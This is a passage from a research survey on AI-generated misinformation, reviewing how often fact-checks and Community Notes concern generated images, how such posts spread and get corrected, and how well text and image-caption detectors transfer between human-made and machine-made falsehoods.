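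Selection probably explains more. Editors choose claims for prominence and potential harm, and a convincing fake of a prime minister has both. They may also prefer cases they can settle quickly. Contributors to Community Notes are a small group who write about whatever they come across and care about. Chrysidis and colleagues cite research showing that the most active 10% write about 58% of the notes. Most misleading posts go unreported, and a post that looks real to everyone who sees it is unlikely to attract a note.

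CONVEX also leaves out posts that users had deleted, or whose accounts X had suspended, before the researchers collected the data. This could make the AI share too low, if users deleted AI-generated fakes after a note exposed them, or too high, if X suspended a network of accounts that was reposting old war footage.

The biggest gap in these figures is machine-written text. If a model changed the town in the caption of the Hereford flood photograph and somebody posted the result, CONVEX would count the post as miscaptioned, because its categories describe the picture, which is real. ImageWhisperer's largest category is "fabricated text claim", with 948 examples, but none of its eight AI techniques is text generation. A fact-checker can show that a sentence is false without knowing who or what wrote it, and usually has no reason to find out. All of these figures therefore measure synthetic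 pictures and videos much better than synthetic misinformation as a whole.

### Is there a flood of synthetic material?

A rise in the share of fact checks that cover AI content doesn't show that total misinformation is rising. If AI content and human-made falsehoods both doubled, the share would stay the same. At Full Fact's 2025 rate of output, a quarter of its fact checks would be about 160 a year. That number can't grow much, however many fakes appear, because the staff can't write many more articles.

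CONVEX comes closer to measuring volume. Its 5,520 AI-generated images from 2025 average about 15 a day on a global platform. A triage system could easily handle that many. But the figure covers only posts that a contributor reported and that were still online, and contributors' time is limited too. The table's figures omit generated posts that nobody noticed, however many there are, but triage software would still have to process them because it screens posts before anyone reports them.

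There is good evidence that AI-generated pictures and videos have grown from a rarity to a substantial minority of the visual misinformation that people catch, but not on whether they make up a large share of everything posted. Measuring that would require a random sample of posts and a reliable way of establishing how each was made. Real pictures with false captions remain the most common problem. A system that checked only for AI-generated images would miss roughly four fifths of the misleading images in CONVEX.

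### Which subjects attract AI-generated images?

Borenstein and colleagues found that the mix varies by subject. They studied 26,979 misleading X posts with images, written mostly in seven languages, and used Qwen3.5, an open vision-language model, to sort the posts by topic and by 25 ways an image can help mislead. Two of the researchers checked a sample of these labels and judged 79.3% correct. The sample included only seven images labelled as AI-generated, and they judged six of those labels correct, so the accuracy of that label is uncertain.

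AI-generated images were unusually common in posts about technology and science. Posts about armed conflict relied more on real pictures from the wrong place, time or event. One post declaring Yemen ready for war in 2025 used a photograph of a military parade held there in September 2023. Posts about vaccination often used screenshots of news articles, which make a false claim look like credible reporting. Posts about law, economics and health often stated the false claim in text inside the image.

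These patterns are relative, so technology can have an unusually high proportion of AI-generated images while politics has more of them in total. Disasters also attract fakes. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) lists AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five false stories that circulated most widely in Europe in September 2026.

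The study also shows that CONVEX's three categories are coarse. The most common technique, found in more than 7,000 posts, was to use an image that gives a slanted impression, for example by exaggerating the significance of a real event. Many other images were decorative and played no part in the deception. CONVEX has no label for either case, so some of its miscaptioned posts may have captions that are accurate but exaggerate or omit something.

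### How far AI-generated posts spread

Chrysidis and colleagues measured the attention each post received by adding up its reposts, likes and replies. They called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for its month, with separate rankings for images and videos. They then calculated a virality share for each category:

virality share = category's share of viral posts / category's share of all posts

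A virality share of 1 means that a category is as common among viral posts as among the rest. Suppose a month has 2,000 posts with images, of which 320 (16%) have AI-generated images and 20 are viral. If AI-generated images were no more popular than others, about three of the viral posts would have them. With a virality share of 1.56, about five would.

| Category | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
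| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

These averages over many months imply that an AI-generated image was roughly 1.7 times as likely as a miscaptioned one to reach the top 1%. Miscaptioned images would still have outnumbered AI-generated ones among viral posts by about two to one, because there were so many more of them overall. The monthly values vary widely because so few posts reach the top 1%, but AI-generated content was over-represented in most months.

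Part of this advantage could come from selection, since every post in the dataset has a note. Contributors may spot familiar war photographs early but overlook AI-generated images until they become popular. CONVEX would then miss the unpopular AI images and make AI images look more viral than they generally are. The score also leaves out views, so it measures how many people reacted to a post rather than how many saw it.

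People reacted to AI-generated posts differently. The researchers put the counts of reposts, replies and likes on a logarithmic scale and standardised them within each month, so that a value of 0 is average. They combined them in an engagement index:

engagement index = reposts + replies − 2 × likes

Miscaptioned posts attracted more reposts and replies relative to likes than AI-generated posts did. People may simply like a dramatic AI-generated picture but argue about an old photograph presented as news from a war. A monitoring tool that looks for heated discussion could therefore detect the war photograph sooner.

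### How quickly users correct them

AI-generated posts took longer to receive their first note than miscaptioned ones. The median delay was 11.69 hours for AI-generated images and 9.41 hours for miscaptioned ones. For videos, it was 11.30 and 9.06 hours. Before X attaches a note to a post, other users rate the note, and it is settled as "helpful" or "not helpful" only when enough people with different political views agree.

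Among posts with notes, AI-generated ones were somewhat more likely than miscaptioned ones to have at least one note reach consensus. This happened for 36.2% of AI-generated videos and 29.5% of miscaptioned videos. The difference was small for images, at 30.5% and 28.4%. Chrysidis and colleagues describe consensus on AI-generated content as quicker, but they measured the number of notes needed rather than the time taken. AI-generated videos needed 1.26 notes on average to reach consensus, and miscaptioned videos needed 1.41.

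The researchers suggest that generated videos still contain visible flaws, and that detection tools give raters shared evidence. The question may also be easier to agree on, since raters who disagree about immigration can still agree that a clip is artificial, whereas a misleading caption on a real clip often leads them to argue about the politics. If visible flaws explain the difference in agreement, it will probably shrink as generators improve.

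Raters never reached a consensus on the notes for nearly two thirds of the AI-generated videos that had them, and a consensus can be that a note is unhelpful. Chrysidis and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced notes across the platform, probably because the notes arrived too late.

A delay of half a day matters most just before a vote. Three days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake spread the false claim that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that the deepfake attracted hundreds of thousands of views within days, although Connolly won. If the first note on a clip like this took the median time on X, more than 11 of the 72 hours left until the vote would pass before anyone proposed a correction.

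## Do text detectors trained on human-written falsehoods work on machine-written ones?

A text misinformation classifier estimates from an article's wording how likely the article is to be false, and a triage system could use that estimate to help choose what to check first. Most of these classifiers were trained on human-written articles. Whether they work on machine-written ones depends partly on how the machine writes, but more on which articles they were trained on.

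### What a text classifier learns

Researchers usually take BERT, or RoBERTa, a later version trained on about ten times as much text, and fine-tune it on articles already labelled true or false. For each article the model produces a probability p that the article is false, and training adjusts the model to reduce its loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here, y is 1 if the article is false and 0 if it is true. The loss is large for a confident wrong answer and small for a confident right one. Because the formula contains nothing about evidence, the model can reduce its loss by counting exclamation marks if the false articles in the training set have more of them than the true ones.

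This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no necessary link to whether a claim is true. Detectors tend to learn shortcuts because the text alone often doesn't show whether a claim is true. If someone changed "Hereford" to "Gloucester" in the caption of the flood photograph, the caption would become false but its style would stay the same. Style is useful only while false stories tend to be written differently from true ones, and a language model can write any story in the tone of a news agency.

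### How authorship gets confused with truth

Suppose a training set has 500 false articles, 400 of them machine-written, and 500 true articles, 50 of them machine-written. A classifier that detects machine-written text perfectly, labels all of it false and labels everything else true would be right about 400 false articles and 450 true ones. It would be 85% accurate without assessing whether any article is true.

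| Mix of articles | False, by machine | False, by people | True, by machine | True, by people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 | 85% |
| Half of each class by machine | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Training pattern reversed | 50 | 450 | 400 | 100 | 15% |

Testing the classifier on more articles from the same collection would also give about 85%, so the usual test wouldn't expose the problem. The problem would show up only when the mix changed, for instance if newspapers began drafting with language models. Training sets like this are easy to create by accident, because a researcher can ask a chatbot for machine-written falsehoods, while true articles are easiest to take from newspapers.

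### The first experiments with ChatGPT

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found this confusion in trained detectors. They took 4,084 false celebrity stories from an existing collection and asked ChatGPT to fabricate an article from each one's headline and summary. In the training data, people had written half of the false stories and ChatGPT the other half, but people had written all the true ones. The large version of RoBERTa caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's false stories but only 78.0% of the human-written ones.

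The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories, and the same detector classified only 24.2% of the paraphrases as true. They also trained a simpler classifier on measurable features of style, such as punctuation and word length. This classifier evidently used ChatGPT's style as a sign of falsehood. Without the features that distinguished ChatGPT's false stories from human-written ones, it detected fewer of ChatGPT's (86.5% instead of 95.8%) and more of the human-written ones (53.9% instead of 47.3%).

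Adding paraphrased true stories to the training set largely removed the bias. RoBERTa then classified 90.7% of such stories as true, and its detection rate for human-written falsehoods rose to 84.5%.

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, used the same material to test many training mixes. The table shows how often the large RoBERTa model was right about each kind of celebrity story.

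| Who wrote the true training stories | Who wrote the false training stories | True, by people | True, by machine | False, by people | False, by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 83.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| People | Half and half | 80.7% | 19.5% | 75.4% | 99.8% |
| People | Machine | 97.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 99.8% |
| Machine | People | 29.0% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 4.4% |
| Machine | Machine | 85.4% | 85.7% | 43.7% | 99.5% |
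| Half and half | Half and half | 66.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 99.3% |

The RoBERTa detector trained only on human writing worked about as well on machine-written stories as on human-written ones. Its training data included no machine-written text, so it couldn't learn to associate that style with falsehood. After human-only training, eight of the ten models tested caught a larger share of the machine-written falsehoods than of the human-written ones.

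Transfer in the other direction was poor. A detector that had seen only machine-written falsehoods caught 12.1% of the human-written ones. But this figure exaggerates the asymmetry, because people had written all the true stories in that training set, so the detector could treat human writing as true. When a machine had written both the true and the false training stories, the detector caught 43.7% of human-written falsehoods. This is still poor, perhaps because people write falsehoods in more varied ways than one chatbot does. ChatGPT's false stories, for example, varied much less in length than human-written stories.

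These results are compatible with the bias that Su, Zhuo and colleagues found. A detector becomes biased against machine-written text when most of the machine-written examples in its training data are false. A detector trained without any machine-written examples has to use other clues, many of which also work on machine-written stories. However, ChatGPT based its false stories on the headlines and summaries of human-written ones, so the two sets covered similar subjects, which probably made it easier for the detectors to work on both.

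Balancing the training set makes the detector more likely to flag human-written true stories as false. When half of each class was machine-written, the detector accepted 66.6% of these stories, compared with 83.7% after human-only training. Among 10,000 such stories, false alarms would rise from about 1,600 to about 3,300. This increase would matter in a triage system, since most of the material it processes is neither false nor worth checking.

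### A new subject can matter more than a new author

Su, Cardie and Nakov also tested their detectors on political stories. After training on human-written celebrity news, RoBERTa still caught 78.4% of machine-written political falsehoods, but it classified only 31.4% of human-written true stories as true. Switching from celebrity news to politics therefore reduced performance far more than switching from human to machine authors.

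The political test had only 97 human-written false stories, and its true stories were about ten times as long as the false ones. This difference in length may have reduced RoBERTa's accuracy in particular, since ELECTRA, a similar model, correctly labeled 75.3% of the true stories. The researchers recommend adding machine-written text to the training set when a detector will be used on new subjects, because this reduces the loss of accuracy between celebrity and political news. With the added text, RoBERTa detected more political falsehoods, but the share of human-written true stories that it labeled correctly fell further, to 22.2%.

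### Is machine-written misinformation harder to detect?

In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) reached a conclusion that appears to contradict the RoBERTa experiments. They had ChatGPT paraphrase human-written misinformation, rewrite it in a "serious, calm and informative" style, or expand its opening sentences into a full article. They then asked general-purpose models such as GPT-4 whether each text was factual, rather than training a classifier.

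GPT-4 recognised 48.6% of the human-written political falsehoods, 34.8% of the rewritten ones and 22.0% of the expanded ones. Its detection of false claims about COVID-19 also fell after rewriting, from 52.7% to 46.5%. Detection did not fall for celebrity gossip, but GPT-4 had caught only 3.8% of the original stories, so it could not have fallen much. Ten people recruited online recognised 40.7% of the human-written political falsehoods and 24.2% of the rewritten ones. Plain paraphrasing made little difference to their detection rate.

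The disagreement probably arose because RoBERTa had been trained on examples that linked ChatGPT's style to falsehood, while GPT-4 and the human readers had not. They treated a calm, informative style as a sign that the article was true. Chen and Shu's comparison contained no true articles, so a judge that called everything false would have scored 100%. The lower scores show that the judges were less suspicious of the rewritten falsehoods, but not whether they became worse at distinguishing false articles from true ones.

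### Falsehoods mixed with true information

The 2023 experiments mostly used stories that were false throughout. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested articles in which true and false information are mixed, as often happens when a person and a model work on a story together. They collected 4,000 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, half true and half false, and used them to generate 6,798 misleading articles by six methods:

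- **Direct request:** the model received a topic and an instruction to write fake news.
- **Expansion:** the model built a story around a false claim.
- **Small changes:** the model altered details of a true claim, as if a report on the Hereford flood gave the wrong number of damaged houses.
- **Mismatch:** the model combined a true claim with the background to a different story.
- **Invented context:** the model surrounded a true claim with made-up background.
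- **Imitation:** the model wrote a false story in the style of an existing news article.

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote most of the articles. Another model then revised them, for instance by adding true facts or quotations from invented experts. Half of the collection went through successive revisions, and the table shows the share of those articles that three general-purpose models recognised as fake.

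| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 10.4% | 67.4% | 91.5% |
| Expansion | 29.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| Small changes | 1.6% | 51.7% | 66.0% |
| Mismatch | 1.8% | 47.3% | 65.8% |
| Invented context | 1.6% | 56.5% | 78.1% |
| Imitation | 12.4% | 63.7% | 74.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 did much better than the older GPT-4o, but all three detected falsehoods less reliably when they were embedded in true information. Adding true facts or adjusting the style generally made an article harder to detect than adding invented experts did, probably because a made-up quotation is another clue that the article is false. More reasoning helped Gemini 3 Flash with all six methods but had mixed effects on GPT-5.1, which did worse on three. Both models date from 2025, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

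Every article in the collection is supposed to be fake, so the table measures recall but not false alarms. Gemini 3 Flash may have beaten GPT-4o partly because it calls more articles fake, including true ones. Some labels are also uncertain. Two researchers reviewed a sample of 480 articles and couldn't establish whether 18 were true or false. Articles with small distortions are the most likely to be hard to label, and the detectors also scored lowest on them.

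### Measuring shortcuts directly

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured how much detectors rely on shortcuts by reversing those shortcuts between training and testing. In one test, a language model rewrote articles in a formal or informal tone. If the false articles were formal and the true ones informal in training, the false articles were informal and the true ones formal in testing. This would hardly affect a detector that judged content, but one that had learned to judge tone would get nearly everything wrong, like the classifier that scores 15% in the last row of the 1,000-article example.

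The team tested seven detectors on 16 collections of news, rumours and other claims. BERT's average accuracy was 78.1% under normal conditions, 8.8% when tone was the shortcut and 7.0% when vocabulary complexity was. Even general rewriting, with no instruction about tone or vocabulary, reduced accuracy to 17.3%. Three detectors designed to resist such biases did little better. These figures measure reliance on a shortcut and don't predict accuracy in ordinary use, where a pattern would rarely reverse completely.

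Shortcuts can also occur naturally. The researchers selected articles from existing collections so that, for example, most false training items were negative in mood and most true ones positive, then again reversed the pattern for the test. This cut the accuracy of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, from 89.7% to 31.0% on a collection of Twitter rumours, but only from 96.1% to 90.2% on a collection of vaccine misinformation. Detectors trained with mood as a shortcut also became better at classifying the mood of unrelated texts, which suggests they had learned to recognise mood instead of falsehood.

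General-purpose models that were given instructions but not trained on the labelled articles were much steadier. Llama 3 scored 58.8% normally and 56.4% when tone was the shortcut. But it still wasn't a good detector, since its normal score was nearly 20 points below BERT's.

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have a language model rewrite every text before it reaches the detector, both in training and in use. The model can paraphrase the text, summarise it or make its tone neutral. Paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy from 8.8% to 58.6% when tone was the shortcut. When general rewriting was the shortcut, summarising worked best and raised accuracy from 17.3% to 44.1%. Both results are well below the normal 78.1%. Rewriting also lowered accuracy by a few points when the shortcut was weak, possibly because it sometimes changed the facts. For example, a summary could omit the number of damaged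 houses when that number was the article's only false statement.

New training data alone is unlikely to solve the problem for good, because people who spread misinformation can change their methods. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of attacks that change the surface features detectors look for while keeping the text's false meaning.

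### Detecting machine authorship

Some detectors are designed to recognise machine-written text, whether it is true or false. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) compared many of these detectors on answers to questions. They trained five detectors related to BERT on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, after matching the answers' lengths so that the detectors couldn't use length as a shortcut. They then tested the detectors on answers from five other models.

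The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On questions from the HC3 collection, RoBERTa scored between 0.976 and 0.993, whichever of the five models had written the answers. On ELI5, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, DeBERTa scored between 0.499 and 0.607, while ELECTRA did much better, at 0.910 to 0.968.

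DeBERTa's failure is hard to interpret. More than two thirds of the HC3 questions also came from a Reddit ELI5 source, so the two collections are more similar than the study's description of them as separate domains suggests. In another test on ELI5, using answers from the model Mistral 7B, DeBERTa ranked the texts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.876. But its accuracy was only 57.3%, because it gave human-written answers an average probability of 0.85 of being machine-written, so its cutoff between human and machine text was in the wrong place.

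Such differences would greatly change the number of false alarms. RoBERTa would wrongly flag 3% of human-written answers to catch 95% of those from one Llama model on HC3 questions, and 41% to catch the same share from a small Qwen model on ELI5 questions. Rewriting can also make detection harder. After a language model revised ChatGPT's HC3 answers twice to make them sound more human, RoBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.962, and that of DistilBERT, a smaller detector, fell from 0.990 to 0.857.

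These tests used short answers from older models, so results could differ for current news articles. Even a perfect authorship detector would not show whether an article is true, as the 1,000-article example showed.

### Can readers recognise machine-written news?

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate news texts on two scales, one from certainly machine-written to certainly human-written and the other from certainly fake to certainly legitimate. The machine-written texts came from six models, including GPT-4o and several small open ones. Authorship ratings did not differ significantly between human-written and machine-written texts (p = 0.38). Each model's average rating was close to the middle of the scale, and the small models were no easier to recognise than the large ones.

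The comparison with human writing is weaker than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so if participants saw all the texts equally often, only about 46 of the 2,318 ratings were of human-written ones. A modest difference could easily go unnoticed in so few ratings. The paper also reports that each person rated at least five texts, which would require more than 5,000 ratings, not 2,318. The finding that people rated texts from all six models similarly is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the few human-written texts.

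People who said they were familiar with fake news were somewhat more accurate, so experienced fact-checkers might do better than the average participant. Accuracy also improved over the first 15 to 20 texts but declined after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Someone screening articles all day would read far more than 30.

### When transfer works

A detector trained on human-written falsehoods can work on machine-written ones if the subject stays the same and the stories are false throughout. Su, Cardie and Nakov found good transfer under those conditions, using ChatGPT's writing from 2023. These experiments don't establish that the result holds for current models or for small falsehoods in otherwise accurate articles. The general-purpose models that Wang and colleagues tested had the most trouble with such articles, and a trained classifier that relies on style would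 have even less evidence to use.

Adding machine-written examples to the training data helps only if they include true articles as well as false ones. Such examples are hard to collect from the web because labellers may not be able to tell whether a person or a machine wrote an article. Researchers can generate examples themselves, but a detector trained on one model's output may learn that model's writing patterns.

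Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a detector has avoided these problems. A useful test measures accuracy separately for true and false articles by people and by machines, and repeats the comparison on a subject that the training set didn't cover. A detector that catches 99% of machine-written falsehoods may look excellent even if it also rejects 80% of machine-written true stories.

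## Do detectors of misleading image-caption pairs transfer between human-made and generated material?

Detectors of misleading image-caption pairs usually lose much of their accuracy on material that differs from their training data. False captions from a generative model are fairly good training examples for detecting false captions written by people. There is little evidence on whether detectors trained on human-made pairs work on generated ones. In the closest available test, a detector built for real photographs did no better than guessing on pictures that a model had altered.

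These detectors are designed to assess the claim that an image and its text make together, not whether a model made the image. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) describes this combined claim, rather than the image alone, as the proper unit of this kind of misinformation.

### How a pair detector works

Most detectors of this type work in three steps:

1. **Encode.** CLIP, which gives matching pictures and captions similar vectors, turns the picture into a vector I and the caption into a vector C. In the version that many detectors use, each vector has 768 numbers.
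2. **Fuse.** The detector combines the two vectors. The simplest way is to join them end to end. A richer version also adds, subtracts and multiplies them position by position, which gives F = [I; I + C; I − C; I × C; C].
3. **Classify.** A small neural network turns F into a probability that the pair is misleading. It learns from labelled pairs, with the same kind of loss as a text classifier.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with I = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Then I − C is (0.2, −0.2), which shows where the picture and caption differ, and I × C is (0.48, 0.48). The two products add up to 0.96, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the usual measure of similarity can be computed from F, which also contains more detail.

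None of these steps looks anything up. CLIP may recognise a famous face or landmark, but a flooded brick street looks much the same in Hereford and Gloucester. A detector can catch a false caption only if the error shows in the two vectors.

### Where the training examples come from

Training a detector takes thousands of labelled pairs, and fact-checkers publish too few. One widely used collection of tweets has more than 16,000 training examples but only 410 different images. Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, has over a million examples with rough labels. Researchers examined 300 of them and judged that picture and text misled together in only about 14%. About 40% were memes, visual jokes and similar material.

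Researchers therefore make misleading pairs out of true ones, usually from news photographs. The table shows the three main methods applied to the Hereford flood photograph.

| Method | Picture | Caption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped pair | A real photograph of another flood | The true Hereford caption | The whole picture is wrong, while many real falsehoods change one detail |
| Changed names | The Hereford photograph | "Residents leave Mill Street in Lagos after the River Wye burst its banks" | The words may contradict each other |
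| Model-written caption | The Hereford photograph | "Residents enjoy a summer swim in Mill Street" | The model may only reword the truth at greater length |

In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) made mismatched image-caption pairs from photographs published by the BBC, The Guardian, USA Today and The Washington Post. Random swaps were too easy to detect, since CLIP chose the right picture 97.4% of the time when given a caption, its own picture and four random ones. The researchers therefore looked for pictures that suited the caption, had a similar caption of their own, showed the same person on another occasion, or showed the same type of scene. The caption and picture had to come from stories at least 30 days apart. The researchers also filtered the pairs so that half of the wrong pictures matched the caption at least as well as the right one, by CLIP's measure.

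Each caption appears twice in NewsCLIPpings, once with its own picture and once with a wrong one, so a detector can't identify the false pairs from the text alone. A detector built on CLIP correctly classified 60.2% of the pairs in a balanced version of the collection. People averaged 65.6% on a sample of 200 pairs without using a search engine. They accepted 96.2% of the true pairs but caught only 35.0% of the false ones.

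Changing names is easier to automate but leaves more clues. In *Synthetic Misinformers*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) used software to find the people, places, organisations and dates in a caption and replace each with another of the same type. They took the replacements either from random captions on the same topic or from the most similar caption CLIP found. The team later cited one swap, which placed the Indian parliament in Bangladesh, as a bad example.

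A detector can spot errors like this without seeing the picture. Luo and colleagues tested an earlier collection of news articles with changed names, in which the task was to pick the article that belonged to a given image. On one set of places, BERT trained on the names alone chose correctly 96% of the time, compared with 76% for the original system, which used both text and image. Text detectors have the same problem with shortcuts, but here the shortcut lets a detector ignore the image.

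### Testing on real falsehoods

A detector that does well on swapped pairs may have learned only how researchers swap them. In *Synthetic Misinformers*, a detector trained on NewsCLIPpings correctly classified 77.1% of new pairs from the same collection. Its accuracy fell to 54.1%, barely above chance, on COSMOS, which contains 850 false examples from the fact-checking site Snopes and 850 true ones from news sources.

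Training on both swapped pairs and changed names raised accuracy on COSMOS to 58.1%, but that detector still caught only 41.9% of the falsehoods. A detector that read only the captions was slightly more accurate, at 59.1%. This was partly due to the makeup of COSMOS. In a sample of 200 pairs, 41% used a picture that merely illustrated a false statement, such as a claim about dead people voting. These pictures add no evidence, so a detector can judge only the wording.

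Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) found in *VERITE* that, on a collection of tweets with 410 training images, a detector given only the images reached 83.7% accuracy, while the same design given both images and text reached about 80%. Many of the images were edited, and each appeared with many different tweets, so a detector could learn to judge the image and ignore the text.

VERITE, the team's own benchmark, makes it much harder to ignore either part. It draws on 338 fact-checks of miscaptioned images by Snopes and Reuters. One concerned a photograph of a collapsed railway bridge that people said came from the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2022. The bridge had actually collapsed in Murmansk, in Russia, in June 2020. The researchers turned each case into up to three pairs:

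- **True pair:** the Murmansk photograph with a correct caption.
- **False-caption pair:** the Murmansk photograph with the claim about the war.
- **Wrong-picture pair:** the correct Murmansk caption with a photograph of a collapsed bridge in Chile.

VERITE has 338 true pairs, 338 pairs with a false caption and 324 with the wrong picture. A detector that reads only the captions must give the same answer for a caption whichever picture appears with it, so it can label at most about two thirds of the 1,000 pairs correctly. The same limit applies to a detector that sees only the pictures. The best detector in the 2023 study put 52.1% of the pairs in the right category, compared with about a third for guessing. Its caption-only version got 43.7% right and its picture-only version 34.8%.

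VERITE is a better test than COSMOS but has two important gaps. The researchers found the wrong pictures themselves through Google's image search, so only the false-caption pairs are falsehoods known to have circulated. They also left out AI-generated pictures made to mislead, and their cases end in January 2023. A good score on VERITE therefore does not show how a detector would handle a large volume of generated material.

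### From generated captions to human-written ones

The same team later used generated captions to train detectors for human-written falsehoods. Their training set, "MisCaption This!", starts from 35,536 true pairs in the training part of NewsCLIPpings. For each real news photograph, it adds one false caption generated by LLaVA-1.6, such as the one about flood victims enjoying a swim. The researchers made four versions of the set, one for each of their secret instructions.

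Papadopoulos and colleagues also designed a new detector, Latent Multimodal Reconstruction, or LAMAR. It imitates fact-checkers, who often expose a false caption by finding out what the picture really shows. During training, LAMAR receives a photograph with either its true caption or a false one and tries to predict the vector of the true caption. The error in this prediction is

reconstruction loss = average of (vector of the true caption − predicted vector)²

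Training reduces the sum of this loss and the usual classification loss. For a new pair, LAMAR predicts a caption vector and passes it to the classifier along with the fused vectors. A gate multiplies each number in the predicted vector by a value between 0 and 1, so some parts can affect the classification more than others. If the predicted vector is close to the actual caption's vector, the pair is more likely to be true.

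For the Hereford photograph with the caption about a summer swim, LAMAR might predict a vector close to the one for "people leaving a flooded street", which would reveal the mismatch. But it outputs only numbers, not a caption a fact-checker could read. It also uses no outside evidence, so it can't recover a date or street name that is in neither the picture nor the caption.

The table shows accuracy on VERITE's true pairs and false-caption pairs after training on three kinds of false caption. The human-written captions came from Fakeddit, and software matched them to news photographs they seemed to suit.

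| Training captions | LAMAR | LAMAR without reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Written by LLaVA-1.6 | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| True captions with changed names | 61.2% | 58.2% |
| Written by people for other pictures | 59.8% | 56.7% |

Generated captions improved LAMAR's accuracy by 4.8 percentage points over changed names and by 6.2 points over the human-written captions. The paper reports these gains as relative improvements of 7.8% and 10.4%. Most of the benefit came from the captions rather than the model's design, since reconstruction added about three points. The generated captions probably helped because they describe the photograph but misrepresent what is happening in it, whereas the Reddit captions were about something else.

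There are good reasons to treat the 66.0% score with caution. The gain over changed names is about 32 of 676 pairs. The researchers also chose the best of their four caption sets by its results on VERITE, which somewhat inflates the final score. More seriously, this two-way test leaves out the wrong-picture pairs, so a detector can again succeed by reading only the captions. A caption-only detector had already reached 64.8% on the test in 2023, and the VERITE study advised other researchers against using this test.

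The full three-way test is fairer. LAMAR scored 54.2% after training on swapped pairs and generated captions, and 53.2% when the human-written captions replaced the generated ones. The small difference in the total hides a large change in the kinds of errors:

| Training captions, with swapped pairs | True pairs recognised | False-caption pairs recognised | Wrong-picture pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
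| Written by LLaVA-1.6 | 58.6% | 58.6% | 44.9% |
| Written by people for other pictures | 89.6% | 18.1% | 51.7% |

With generated captions, LAMAR found more than three times as many false captions, but it would also wrongly flag about 4,100 of every 10,000 true posts instead of about 1,000. A triage system could use such a detector to rank posts but not to decide which ones deserve a correction.

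The study also found that a high score on generated captions can go with a lower score on human-written ones. LLaVA-1.6 sometimes added irrelevant details, such as parked cars in a true caption about a shopping centre in Kigali. Two older detectors did best on new captions from the same model, with accuracy of up to 83.4%, when the researchers kept all the generated captions. They did best on VERITE, at 61.8% and 63.3%, when the researchers removed every generated caption more than ten characters longer than the original. Length may have been one of the clues that worked on LLaVA-1.6's captions but not on people's.

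Training on swapped pairs transferred better to VERITE than it had to COSMOS. After training on NewsCLIPpings, LAMAR correctly classified 84.7% of new pairs from that collection and 76.3% of VERITE's true and wrong-picture pairs. Researchers also made VERITE's wrong-picture pairs by swapping pictures, which probably explains the small drop.

### Comparing a pair with its generated counterparts

Shalabi and colleagues instead built a detector that generates material to compare with each post. Stable Diffusion makes a picture from the post's caption, and BLIP-2 writes a caption for its picture. If the original picture and caption belong together, the generated versions should resemble them. Three models measure the similarity between the original picture and caption, between the two captions, and between the two pictures. A small neural network then uses the three scores to decide whether the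 original pair matches.

This detector classified about 68% of the pairs in NewsCLIPpings correctly, compared with 66.1% for the best earlier method that Shalabi and colleagues listed. It reached 67% using only the first two scores, so generating a picture for every caption added one percentage point. The detector from *Synthetic Misinformers* reached 77.1% on the same collection without generating anything.

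Generic captions limit the method, because BLIP-2's description of the Hereford photograph would be about as similar to a caption about Gloucester as to one about Hereford. Shalabi and colleagues tested the detector only on swapped pairs of real pictures and captions. Their experiment therefore shows that generated material can help slightly with human-made material, but it does not show that the detector works on generated misinformation or on real cases.

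### From human-made falsehoods to generated pictures

There is still no good test of whether a detector trained on misleading posts made by people works on misleading posts with generated pictures. Such a test would cover similar subjects in both sets and include true posts of both kinds. Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, come closest, although they set out to test something narrower.

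The MIC-Bench benchmark starts with 4,406 news photographs and captions from The New York Times. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 changed a single detail so that the picture contradicted the true caption. In a 1951 New York street scene, for example, a pizza sign became a poster for the 2014 World Cup. Outside the Chinese liaison office in Hong Kong, a Chinese flag became a South African one. Two people checked every edited picture in the test set and rejected 132 of 1,533.

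The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent pairs. Random guessing gives about 0.50. Half of the test used inserted details, such as a flag, that also occurred in the training data, and the other half used new ones.

| Detector | Designed for | Details seen in training | New details |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a similarity threshold | General matching of pictures and text | 0.399 | 0.407 |
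| SNIFFER | Real photographs in a false context | 0.467 | 0.441 |
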